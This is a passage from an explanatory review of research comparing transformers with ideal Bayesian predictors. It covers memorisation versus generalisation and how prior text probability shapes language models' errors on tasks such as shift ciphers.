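Each $H$ is an entropy, the average uncertainty in bits about the next value. The formula measures the information that a pair of independent chains cannot capture. The prediction of 2.237 bits is for an infinitely long sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the ideal predictor's regret is 2.299 bits, so the two-layer network's regret differs from it by only 0.010 bits. On ordinary product sequences, the same network's regret is 0.066 bits.

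This agreement is stronger evidence than a small gap on the training distribution. Training directly rewards a small gap there, so any sufficiently flexible predictor should eventually achieve one. Training does almost nothing to shape predictions for scrambled labels, where the ideal predictor for the training family performs poorly. A program that counted transitions among the 64 labels would eventually learn the scrambled source, and its regret would approach zero, but the network made the same lasting error as the ideal predictor. The agreement takes time to appear. After 32 tokens, the two-layer network was still 0.209 bits worse than the ideal, and the four-layer network was 0.062 bits worse.

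In the test with new tables, the researchers replaced the transition table for the rows, or the tables for both rows and columns, after 256 tokens. The log losses of independent parts add up, so replacing two tables should add twice as much regret as replacing one. But passing this test doesn't show that the network matches the ideal predictor. The predicted regret of 0.345 is double the network's own added regret from replacing one table (about 0.173), so any predictor that treats rows and columns separately and alike would pass. A more direct comparison is the total regret after 1,024 tokens with both tables replaced, which was 0.416 for the network and 0.417 for the ideal predictor.

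The other two tests stay within the training family and identify which information the network uses. When a token appears for the first time, the network has not yet seen what follows it. The network trained on shared-base sources then uses the other rows, while the network trained on uniform-base sources correctly ignores them. Token frequencies alone would not be enough to match the networks' performance. At $L=8$ after 64 tokens, a predictor based only on these frequencies loses 0.211 bits to the ideal, while the two eight-layer networks lose 0.012 and 0.007.

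Copying means raising the probability of whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. To measure how much copying improves prediction, Feder and Urbanke trained one network on ordinary sequences and another on shuffled copies, which preserve token frequencies but not order. At $L=0$, order carries no information, and looking for patterns in it slightly worsens prediction. At $L=2$ and $L=3$, copying should help, and the network trained on ordinary sequences gained about as much as predicted.

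One of the coin networks did depart from its ideal predictor on sequences outside the training family. The researchers gave both networks sequences whose bias changed from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses. The network trained on uniform biases stayed within 0.009 bits of its ideal predictor. The network trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 differed from its ideal predictor by up to 0.174 bits because it adapted to the change sooner. This is probably because its training data contained almost no sequences with the nearly equal counts of heads and tails that build up after the change.

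### Bayesian wind tunnels

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Naman Agarwal, Siddhartha Dalal and Vishal Misra compare network architectures on four controlled tasks of this kind, which they call "Bayesian wind tunnels".

In one task, a hidden one-to-one rule maps 20 symbols to one another. The network is given some of the pairs and has to predict the partner of a new symbol. There are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible rules, too many to memorise. The ideal predictor gives equal probability to every output not yet used, so the entropy of its prediction falls from 4.32 bits for the first pair to 1 bit for the nineteenth. The other three tasks are tracking the hidden state of a five-state hidden Markov model, linear regression, and recalling which item was paired with a given cue.

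The main measure is the average difference between the entropy of the network's forecast and that of the ideal forecast. Transformers with about 2.7 million weights had errors of 0.003 bits on the one-to-one rules and 0.000075 bits on the hidden Markov models. Two different forecasts can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the probabilities directly. On new symbols in the one-to-one task, the network misplaced about 2.7% of the probability, which is still a close match but not as close as one might expect from the 0.003-bit error. The hidden Markov task is easier than the hidden-label task in one respect, because each sequence begins with the Markov model's probability tables, so the network has to track the hidden state but not infer the tables.

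Agarwal and colleagues divide Bayesian inference into three operations. Accumulation is adding up evidence about something fixed. Transport is updating a belief about something that changes, such as a hidden state. Binding is finding an earlier item by its content. They compared transformers with LSTMs, Mamba, and a plain feed-forward network of matching size. Mamba is a newer recurrent network whose memory updates depend on the input. The feed-forward network receives all the earlier tokens at once but has no attention or recurrence.

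| Architecture | Accumulation: one-to-one rules (error, bits) | Transport: hidden Markov models (error, bits) | Binding: recall (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance level |

The transformer figures differ from those above because this comparison used different transformers. On regression, the feed-forward network's forecasts diverged from the ideal by 0.32 bits and the transformer's by 0.05.

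The feed-forward result shows that having enough weights and seeing the whole input are not sufficient, at least with ordinary training. The LSTM's failure is harder to interpret, because Hu and colleagues found some hidden Markov models that recurrent networks learned and transformers did not. The difference may arise because the wind tunnel has new probability tables in every sequence, so a network must look up the right entries as well as update its belief. The lookup may itself require binding. Agarwal and colleagues limit their conclusions to what each architecture learned with their training settings.

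The layers of these transformers have roughly distinct roles. In the first layer, the attention keys for different symbols point in nearly perpendicular directions, which keeps the symbols distinct. In later layers, attention narrows to the possibilities that the evidence has not ruled out. The attention outputs eventually lie along a curve ordered by how uncertain the ideal forecast is, and this ordering keeps improving after the attention pattern has settled. Removing any one layer increased the error more than tenfold, which shows that the layers are needed but not that each one performs a step of Bayes' rule. Another experiment disabled attention in only the top two layers. The error was 0.0016 bits at the training length of 20 steps, but 1.79 bits at 50 steps, compared with 0.029 bits for the full transformer. A transformer can therefore be accurate at the training length while using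 a procedure that fails on longer inputs.

### Choosing between kinds of rule

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) also made the kind of rule uncertain. In its first task, 16 symbols are arranged in a circle. Half the sequences use a rule that shifts every symbol by the same number of places, and half use an arbitrary one-to-one rule. Suppose three pairs all fit the same shift. Their probability is 1/16 under the shift rules and 1/(16 × 15 × 14) under the arbitrary rules. The odds are therefore 210 to 1 in favour of a shift, although both kinds of rule fit the data perfectly. The ideal predictor favours the simpler kind because that kind spreads its probability over fewer possibilities.

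A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned this task to within 0.12 bits of the ideal entropy when each label always meant the same position in the circle. When the labels were reshuffled for every sequence, with a key at the start giving their order, the error rose to 1.28 bits, and it was still 1.17 bits for a network with 316 million weights. Arbitrary labels that stayed the same across sequences gave an error of only 0.009 bits. The difficulty was in combining decoding the key with applying a shift. A network trained only to decode the key reached 100% accuracy, but one trained to do both reached only 18.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

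Reshuffling the labels did not noticeably increase the error when the transformer could recognise the rule without arithmetic. An involution swaps symbols in pairs, so if A maps to B, then B maps to A. The transformer distinguished involutions from arbitrary rules with an error of about 0.01 bits whether or not the labels changed. It also learned to tell involutions from rules that move symbols in cycles of three, with an error of 0.077 bits. But it did poorly on rules of the form $ax+b$ modulo 17, even with fixed labels. The error was 1.11 bits, and a network nine times larger did no better. Dalal and colleagues did not try the longer training and gradual curriculum that had helped with shifts, so these rules may still be learnable.

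Renaming the symbols does not affect an ideal predictor that has the key, so an analysis that assumes no computational limits would not have predicted these failures. The networks still failed in systematic ways. With reshuffled labels, the network learned to rule out outputs already used, as if every rule were arbitrary. The two-layer networks with hidden labels performed about as well as a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. A Bayesian model with a more limited set of hypotheses may therefore describe both cases fairly well, but choosing that set in advance would require knowing what the network can learn.

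### Larger models

Feder and Urbanke used networks with at most 26 million weights and sources with at most 64 symbols. Llama 3.1 405B has more than 15,000 times as many weights, and there is no exact Bayesian benchmark for its training text.

Dalal and colleagues gave their involution task to five commercial models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' uncertainty generally fell as they saw more examples, but their entropy errors ranged from 0.55 to 1.07 bits, compared with 0.011 bits for the small transformer trained on the task. Part of this difference comes from the measurements, which relied on either the five most probable tokens or 20 sampled answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest entropy error of the five, but its implied probability that the rule was an involution was off by 0.50 on average, the largest such error.

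## Can a rational model predict whether a network memorises or generalises?

In most of the experiments so far, every training sequence came from a newly drawn coin, table or rule. Suppose instead that a researcher draws 100 tasks and generates every training sequence from one of them. The log-loss argument still applies, and it implies that the lowest expected loss belongs to the memorising predictor, which is the Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only those 100 tasks. This predictor does badly on a new task because it treats every sequence as coming from one of the old ones.

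Transformers trained this way often do well on new tasks anyway. Some lose this ability later in training, while their training loss keeps falling. The log-loss argument explains why a network might end up memorising, but not why it would generalise first.

### How many tasks are enough?

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of training tasks to see how the network's behaviour changed. Each task is a list of eight hidden coefficients, $w$, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution centred on zero. Each sequence contains up to 16 examples from one task. Each example pairs an input $x$ of eight numbers with an output $y$, which is $w\cdot x$ plus noise. The network has to predict each output from the examples before it.

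Two Bayesian predictors serve as benchmarks, and they differ only in their priors. The memorising predictor estimates the coefficients by averaging the training tasks $w_i$, each weighted by how well it fits the examples:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\sum_i p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The generalising predictor has a prior that covers every task the Gaussian could produce. In this setting it is the same as ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits the examples while keeping the coefficients small.

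With up to about 64 training tasks, the network closely matched the memorising predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, its forecasts moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then gave the network more sequences from the same tasks. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, extra training moved its forecasts away from ridge regression and towards memorising, as one would expect. But above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, extra training moved them closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

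The word "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title refers to this result. Raventós and colleagues mean only that the network does not behave like the Bayesian predictor for the tasks it trained on. Ridge regression is itself exactly Bayesian for a broader prior.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had memorised the tasks but stored them imprecisely. They replaced each task in the memorising predictor's prior with a cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than this predictor. The researchers also found that adding layers to a small network raised the threshold, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered it. So the threshold depends on how easily a network can memorise, as well as on the tasks.

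### Generalisation that fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on artificial data that could be predicted either from the context or from information stored in the networks' weights. The networks first learned to use the context. With further training, they lost this ability and relied on their weights instead, while the training loss kept falling. Researchers call this transient generalisation.

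*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect in regression, where Panwar and colleagues had noticed it earlier. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards ridge regression's loss, then climbed back to the memorising predictor's. With 362 tasks or more, the networks stayed close to ridge regression until training ended. This threshold is far below the one Raventós and colleagues found, although both studies used eight coefficients. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a simplified model, where the loss on new tasks rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100.

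### A weighted average of two predictors

Daniel Wurgaft, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues try to predict all of these effects with one formula in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained small transformers in three settings.

| Setting | A task | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | An urn with its own mix of ball types | Averages the training urns, weighted by how well they fit the draws so far | Counts the balls of each type, adding one to each count |
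| Linear regression | A list of coefficients | Averages the training tasks, weighted by how well they fit the examples | Ridge regression |
| Classification | An item with a label, 0 or 1 | Compares the query with the items seen in training and ignores the context | Finds similar items in the context and uses their labels |

A coin can be treated as an urn with two types of ball. If the training set consisted of two coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, the memorising predictor would be ideal for those two coins, and the generalising predictor would be ideal for coins with uniformly distributed biases. In the classification setting, a sequence shows noisy copies of several labelled items, then another noisy copy of one of them, and the network has to predict the label of that last copy.

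Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks and compared the networks' forecasts with those of both predictors throughout training. They summarised each comparison as a relative distance, which is 0 if the network matches the generalising predictor and 1 if it matches the memorising predictor. In all three settings, networks with few training tasks ended up near 1 and networks with many ended up near 0. Networks with an intermediate number started closer to 0 and moved towards 1 as training continued.

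The model treats the network's forecast as a mixture of the memorising predictor's forecast $M$ and the generalising predictor's forecast $G$:

$$\text{forecast}=p_M\,M+(1-p_M)\,G.$$

The weight $p_M$ is the posterior probability of the memorising predictor given the training data. The model therefore has two layers of Bayesian inference. Training updates the probabilities of the two predictors, and each predictor uses the context to update the probabilities of tasks. An earlier method used the same kind of mixture but fitted a separate weight for every combination of training time and number of tasks, which would have required over 900 fitted numbers in many of these experiments. Wurgaft and colleagues instead calculate the weight from a formula with three fitted numbers.

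### Deriving the log odds

Let $N$ be the number of training steps and $D$ the number of training tasks. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of memorising over generalising are

$$\eta=\ln\frac{P(\text{data}\mid M)}{P(\text{data}\mid G)}+\ln\frac{P(M)}{P(G)}.$$

The first term measures how much better the memorising predictor fits the training data than the generalising predictor does. A predictor's log likelihood is minus its total log loss, so each sequence adds $\Delta L$ on average, where $\Delta L$ is the generalising predictor's average loss minus the memorising predictor's. An ideal observer would collect this evidence at a constant rate. Neural networks learn less efficiently, and their loss typically falls as a power law, $L(N)\approx L(\infty)+A/N^{\alpha}$. Wurgaft and colleagues add up the term $A/N^{\alpha}$ over the $N$ steps and divide by the loss of an ideal predictor to get the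 effective amount of data, $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, 10,000 steps provide only ten times as much evidence as 100 steps.

Researchers have often documented power laws in training loss, but converting the loss curve into an amount of evidence is a rough approximation. The constant $\gamma$ includes a predictor's average loss, which changes with the number of tasks, yet the model uses the same $\gamma$ for every number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues also choose $\alpha$ to fit the network's forecasts instead of measuring it from the loss curve.

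The second term, the prior, rests on evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. Wurgaft and colleagues measure the complexity of a predictor $Q$ by its Kolmogorov complexity $K(Q)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that carries it out. They set $P(Q)\propto 2^{-K(Q)^{\beta}}$, where the exponent $\beta$ converts program length into difficulty for a transformer. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) similarly treats training as a search for the shortest description of the data, which implies that the features a network relies on depend on how much data it has.

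Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so the researchers estimated it from the size of compressed files. For each predictor, they compressed its Python code and any data it needs with four standard programs and kept the smallest size. The memorising predictor needs a list of all its training tasks, so its file grows with $D$. This measure is crude, because a calculation that takes one line of Python may be hard for a transformer to learn.

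Putting the two terms together gives

$$\eta(N,D)=\underbrace{\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)}_{\text{evidence from training}}-\underbrace{\ln 2\,\big(K_M(D)^{\beta}-K_G(D)^{\beta}\big)}_{\text{complexity term}},\qquad p_M=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

Early in training the complexity term dominates, so the network generalises. Evidence for memorising accumulates until it outweighs the complexity term, and the network switches to memorising. This happens almost at once when there are very few tasks, because the list of tasks is short and memorising them greatly reduces the loss. The switch takes far longer with very many tasks, since the list is long and the two predictors make nearly the same predictions.

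### When does memorising take over?

The two predictors have equal weight when $\eta=0$. Solving for $N$ gives the crossover time

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\text{complexity term}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha=0.5$, $\gamma\,\Delta L=0.1$ and the complexity term is 10. Then $N^*=(10/0.1)^2=10{,}000$ steps. Doubling the complexity term to 20 raises $N^*$ to 40,000.

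| Training steps | Weight on memorising, complexity term 10 | Weight on memorising, complexity term 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 6,400 | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 14,400 | 88% | under 0.1% |
| 22,500 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 40,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

Adding tasks also shrinks the difference in loss. If that difference halves as the complexity term doubles, the crossover moves from 10,000 steps to 160,000. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predicted that the crossover time would grow faster than the number of tasks.

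### How well does the formula fit?

Wurgaft and colleagues made 72 maps of network behaviour, one for each combination of setting, context length, task dimension and network width. Each map covered 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. They chose $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to match the network's forecasts on 80% of the conditions in each map and tested the formula on the rest. The mean $R^2$ between the formula's forecasts and the network's was 0.97 in regression (1 is a perfect fit). The mean agreement was 0.92 in classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 in the urn setting.

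These scores somewhat overstate the formula's success, because any weight gives a good forecast where the two predictors nearly agree. The held-out conditions also came from the same map as the fitted ones, so they were an easier test than a much longer run would have been. The correlation between the calculated weight and the relative distance is more informative. It was 0.98 or 0.99 in each setting, although the fitting procedure never used the relative distance.

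All three parameters were necessary. Without $\beta$, the formula penalised complexity much too severely, and without $\alpha$, it predicted that networks would memorise much too quickly. The best-fitting $\beta$ was smaller for networks with wider layers, which memorised more. That fits the idea that complexity matters less in a larger network, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted $\beta$ separately for each width, so the formula did not predict the change.

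The rational model also predicts that the weight on memorising should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$, and that behaviour should change fastest near the crossover. Both predictions held in the urn setting. But many of the curves levelled off before the network had fully switched to memorising, whereas the formula implies a complete switch. Gradually reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, sometimes fixed this. In regression, this worked when the learning rate had built up over the first 500 steps but not when it had built up over 5,000.

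The complexity measure failed in three of the classification maps. With few tasks, the two predictors had similar losses and their compressed files were about the same size. The formula therefore did not strongly favour memorising, but the networks memorised anyway. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five for these maps. This made the fit good, though the formula still gave memorising too little weight in places. They disclose this correction, but they chose it after seeing the misfit.

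The formula also doesn't cover the start of training, when the network resembles neither predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it only on sequences from the training tasks, so they have not shown that it can predict the network's forecasts on new tasks, where the difference between memorising and generalising matters most. They suggest that a similar analysis might explain how behaviour shifts as the context grows.

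### Does memorising always win in the end?

The memorising predictor has a lower training loss than the generalising predictor for any finite number of tasks, so the formula always gives a finite crossover time, though it may be long. Raventós and colleagues concluded instead that networks above the threshold learn in a fundamentally different way.

To test whether their networks simply needed more training, they trained a small network four times as long, for 2 million steps, and the threshold did not move. They also recorded the step at which each network came closest to ridge regression before moving away from it. Up to 1,024 tasks, this step grew roughly as the number of tasks to the power 0.47, so four times as many tasks delayed it by a factor of about 1.9. Beyond 1,024 tasks, the networks never moved away from ridge regression during the run. This is good evidence against simply extrapolating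 that power law, but weaker evidence against Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, which allows the delay to grow much faster once the two predictors nearly agree.

Wurgaft and colleagues trained regression networks on 256 and 512 tasks, and these still generalised after 100,000 steps. Their forecasts were moving closer to both ridge regression, the generalising predictor, and the memorising predictor, but faster towards the memorising one. A network can therefore drift towards memorising even as it gets closer to ridge regression, though this result doesn't show that these networks would ever end up memorising. In the urn setting, Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks for up to 10 million steps to look for late crossovers, and the last two they observed came later than the formula predicted.

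Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence of a real limit. They trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of Markov chains with ten states. They measured the delay between a network beginning to generalise and its training loss falling below the generalising predictor's. A loss that low requires some memorising. The delay grew roughly in proportion to $1/(7{,}000-K)^2$, where $K$ is the number of chains. By this rule, the delay would be 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500, and infinite with 7,000.

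The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, but Gibson and colleagues got a consistent estimate by counting the chains the networks had memorised. They attribute the limit to the network's capacity to store and retrieve the chains. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has no such limit, because a longer list of tasks only increases a finite penalty.

### Other routes to a loss-complexity tradeoff

Carroll and colleagues had already explained transient generalisation as a tradeoff between loss and complexity, using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models in which many different weight settings give the same behaviour. Imagine a Bayesian observer who assigns probabilities to the network's possible weights. A simple solution can have a high total probability because a large region of weights produces it, even if its loss is slightly higher. After $n$ samples, the log odds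 of memorising over generalising are approximately

$$n\,\Delta\ell-\Delta\lambda\,\ln n,$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the reduction in loss from memorising. The other quantity, $\Delta\lambda$, is the difference in the local learning coefficient, which is roughly the number of parameters that a solution effectively uses.

This formula also predicts that the network generalises first and memorises later, but with different timing. If $\Delta\ell$ is 0.01 and $\Delta\lambda$ is 10, the crossover comes after about 9,100 samples. Doubling $\Delta\lambda$ moves it to about 19,800 samples, roughly 2.2 times as many. In the worked example for Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, doubling the complexity term quadrupled the crossover time. Experiments that varied complexity while holding the loss difference fixed could in principle distinguish the two formulas.

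Carroll and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient by making small random changes to a trained network's weights and measuring how much the loss rose. In networks that memorised, the coefficient increased with the number of tasks. It overtook the value for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where transient generalisation began, as their explanation requires. It unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks only partly matched the memorising predictor.

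This measure reflects what is complex for a transformer, while one based on compressed Python code may not. But calculating it requires the weights of a network that has already learned the solution, so Carroll and colleagues offer a qualitative explanation and do not predict when the crossover happens. They also point out that ordinary training is not Bayesian inference over weights, and leave open why transient generalisation stops above the threshold.

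Eric Elmoznino and colleagues derive a similar tradeoff from data compression in *In-context learning and Occam's razor*. Suppose a sender transmits a dataset one item at a time, and both sender and receiver update their forecasts after each item. The number of bits needed for each item is its log loss in base 2, so the total is the loss that next-token prediction minimises. Ten coin tosses with eight heads and two tails take 8.95 bits if the forecaster starts with a uniform prior, but would take 7.22 bits if both sides already knew that the probability of heads was 0.8. The extra 1.73 bits are needed because the forecaster has to learn that probability from the tosses. A more complicated pattern would usually take longer to learn and require more extra bits, so minimising the total favours learners that infer simple models from the context.

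The compression argument concerns the complexity of the model that a network infers from its context, such as the bias of a coin, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues' account concerns the complexity of the strategy that the network learns in its weights during training. The compression argument gives a reason to expect networks to favour simple explanations of their input, but it does not predict when a network will switch from generalising to memorising.

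### What loss and complexity leave out

Gibson and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the speed of learning matters in its own right. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains went straight to memorising, while those trained on more chains generalised first. Gibson and colleagues also trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains with different random seeds. Some began to generalise early, and others still had not after 50,000 steps. A formula that depends only on training time and the number of tasks gives all 64 networks the same weight on memorising.

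Gibson and colleagues then slowed learning in the part of the network that generalises, without changing what the network could compute. The threshold roughly doubled. The losses and complexities of the two predictors had not changed, so Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could account for the shift only by refitting its parameters. Gibson and colleagues explain the shift as a race in which the strategy that gets ahead early receives more of the training signal, which slows the other down. In a separate test, they gave the network the identity of the chain that produced each sequence, and the threshold rose tenfold. Both accounts can explain that result, because the extra information makes memorising easier.

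*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) poses a more direct challenge. It analyses regression with kernel machines, simpler learners that can only combine a fixed set of features. The memorising predictor can be written as a sum of polynomial terms, and a kernel machine learns the simplest terms first. The terms up to degree three depend on the training tasks only through their mean and covariance, and together they come close to ridge regression. Higher-degree terms depend on finer details of the training tasks and pull the forecasts towards those tasks. On this account, a network that generalises has learned only the simpler terms of the memorising predictor.

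The theory predicts transient generalisation without fitting any curves to training runs. As in the rational account, simple solutions come before complicated ones, but the theory implies that the number of tasks matters only indirectly. A large random sample of tasks usually resembles the Gaussian distribution it came from, which has no structure beyond its mean and covariance, so the higher-degree terms have little to capture. A small set of tasks with the right mean and covariance should therefore allow generalisation too. Turnbull and Simon confirmed this with a network whose features were fixed. Trained on four carefully chosen tasks with three coefficients each, it generalised almost perfectly and had not memorised the tasks after a billion samples. However, fixed features make memorising unusually slow, so the result may not carry over to transformers.

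They therefore trained 12-layer transformers on three sets of 256 tasks with the same mean and covariance but different kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a Gaussian's. The network trained on an ordinary random set first generalised and then memorised. Reducing the excess kurtosis to 30% of its original value delayed memorisation, and with no excess kurtosis the network kept generalising for the whole run. The three sets were the same size, so a complexity measure based mainly on the length of the task list gives little reason to expect such different timing.

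*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) also found that greater task diversity narrows the gap between old and new tasks, both in kernel learners and in networks that learn their own features, so at least part of the effect is not specific to transformers. However, Turnbull and Simon's derivation covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs, while Wurgaft and colleagues' formula also fits the urn and classification settings. In regression, a complexity measure that reflected the distribution of tasks as well as their number might bring the two accounts into closer agreement.

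## Can the training objective predict where large language models make errors?

Researchers have no exact Bayesian benchmark for ordinary English, but they can still make rougher predictions about large language models. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) used Anderson's rational analysis, which considers a system's goal, environment and computational limits, to work out which questions should be hard for a system trained to predict internet text.

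McCoy and colleagues use the shift cipher as their running example. It replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Moving each letter back the same number of places decodes the message. The procedure is the same for every message and every shift, and each message has one right answer, so someone who has mastered it should do about equally well on all of them. McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would do better on some than on others.

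### Why the prior matters when only one answer is right

A model that decodes a message should give the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\;\propto\;P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

The likelihood, $P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})$, is the probability that a sentence would turn into this coded message. The prior, $P(\text{output})$, is the probability of the sentence as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the likelihood is 1 for the right sentence and 0 for every other, so the prior has no effect. But neural networks rarely produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and when a wrong sentence has even a small likelihood, its prior affects the result.

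Suppose a model gives the right decoding a likelihood of 0.9 and a similar sentence a likelihood of 0.1, but the similar sentence is 20 times more common. Multiplying each likelihood by the sentence's relative frequency gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the right decoding has a probability of 0.9/2.9, or 31%. In log odds, the evidence adds 2.20 to the right decoding and the prior subtracts 3.00. The table shows how the result changes with other invented numbers.

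| Likelihood of right and wrong sentence | Right one 20 times rarer | Equally common | Right one 20 times more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 31% | 90% | 99.4% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 83% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 and 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that always chose the more probable sentence would make an error only in the top left case. If the likelihoods are 0.9 for the right sentence and 0.1 for the wrong one, the model would choose the wrong sentence when it is more than nine times as common as the right one.

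GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, made errors of this kind. McCoy and colleagues took common sentences, replaced one word in each with a less likely word that still fitted the grammar, and encoded the results by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet. In one altered sentence, some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". The encoded words, "punagrq" and "punatrq", differ by one letter. When decoding the altered sentences, GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 gave the more common original more often than the correct answer.

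The equation alone does not predict any errors, because any model's output probabilities can be split into a likelihood and a prior, even if the model never makes a mistake. The argument also needs the assumption that training leaves the likelihood noisy but the prior fairly accurate. This is plausible for ciphers, because the web contains far more ordinary English than coded messages. An ideal predictor that knew the cipher would make none of these errors, so the prediction depends on the network's limits, like the small transformers' trouble with reshuffled labels.

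### Three predictions

The first prediction is that a model will be more accurate when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even if the input fully determines the answer. The other two are about when the likelihood will be especially noisy. A model has seen few examples of a rare task, so it should do worse on it than on an equally simple common one. It has also had less experience with improbable inputs, so it may process them less reliably.

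McCoy and colleagues expected input probability to matter less than task frequency or output probability. Neural networks usually generalise to new inputs that resemble familiar ones. For example, a network that has learned to shift letters can also shift them in an unusual sentence. Input probability should therefore matter only where the model needs experience with that particular input. Generalising to a new task is harder, so they expected task frequency to matter routinely. The output's prior probability should matter whenever the model is at all uncertain about the answer, which is most of the time.

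The argument also covers cases where a model has almost no idea how to do the task. The likelihood is then nearly the same for every sentence, so the answer comes almost entirely from the prior. GPT-4's errors on rare shifts often fit this pattern. One message, encoded with a shift of 10, was about a university professor who had founded a newspaper, but GPT-4 answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. In an example with a shift of 12 from the 2023 version of the paper, *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

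### Tests on the GPT-4 generation

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0 on 11 tasks. The tasks included decoding ciphers, reversing lists of words, counting, sorting, multiplying, and moving each "a", "an" or "the" in front of the word before it. In their prompts, they described the task and asked for the answer, without asking the model to reason step by step. They chose tasks they expected the models to make errors on, so the scores are a poor measure of how accurate the models were in everyday use.

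The experiment used three kinds of sentence to vary the probability of the answer. The probable sentences came from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The second kind had unlikely words swapped in, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" The third kind shuffled the words of the second, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The probabilities were checked with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

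| Task | What varied | Accuracy, probable or common version | Accuracy, improbable or rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher with a shift of 13 | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping articles | Answer | 83% | 2% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Variant of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Input | 21% | 11% |

Output probability had a statistically significant effect for every model on the five tasks used to test it, with two exceptions. Gemini 1.0 decoded no ciphers, and Claude 3 formed acronyms about equally well whether the output was probable or improbable. In a related pattern, several models counted the words in a list unusually accurately when the number of words was a multiple of ten, and multiples of ten are the numbers that appear most often in text. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how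 common the number was (0.84) than with how large it was (0.70).

To measure task frequency, the researchers counted how often each shift appears in C4, a large collection of web text. The most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with each of these shifts, but fewer than 3% with any other shift. Claude 3 handled some rare shifts well, though its accuracy was also highest at 13.

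Besides being common, a shift of 13 gives the same result forward and backward, because the alphabet has 26 letters. A model that shifts in the wrong direction therefore still gets the right answer, which could account for part of the peak at 13. This symmetry cannot explain why GPT-4 could decode a shift of 3 but almost never a shift of 2, which requires less counting, whereas frequency explains that difference well.

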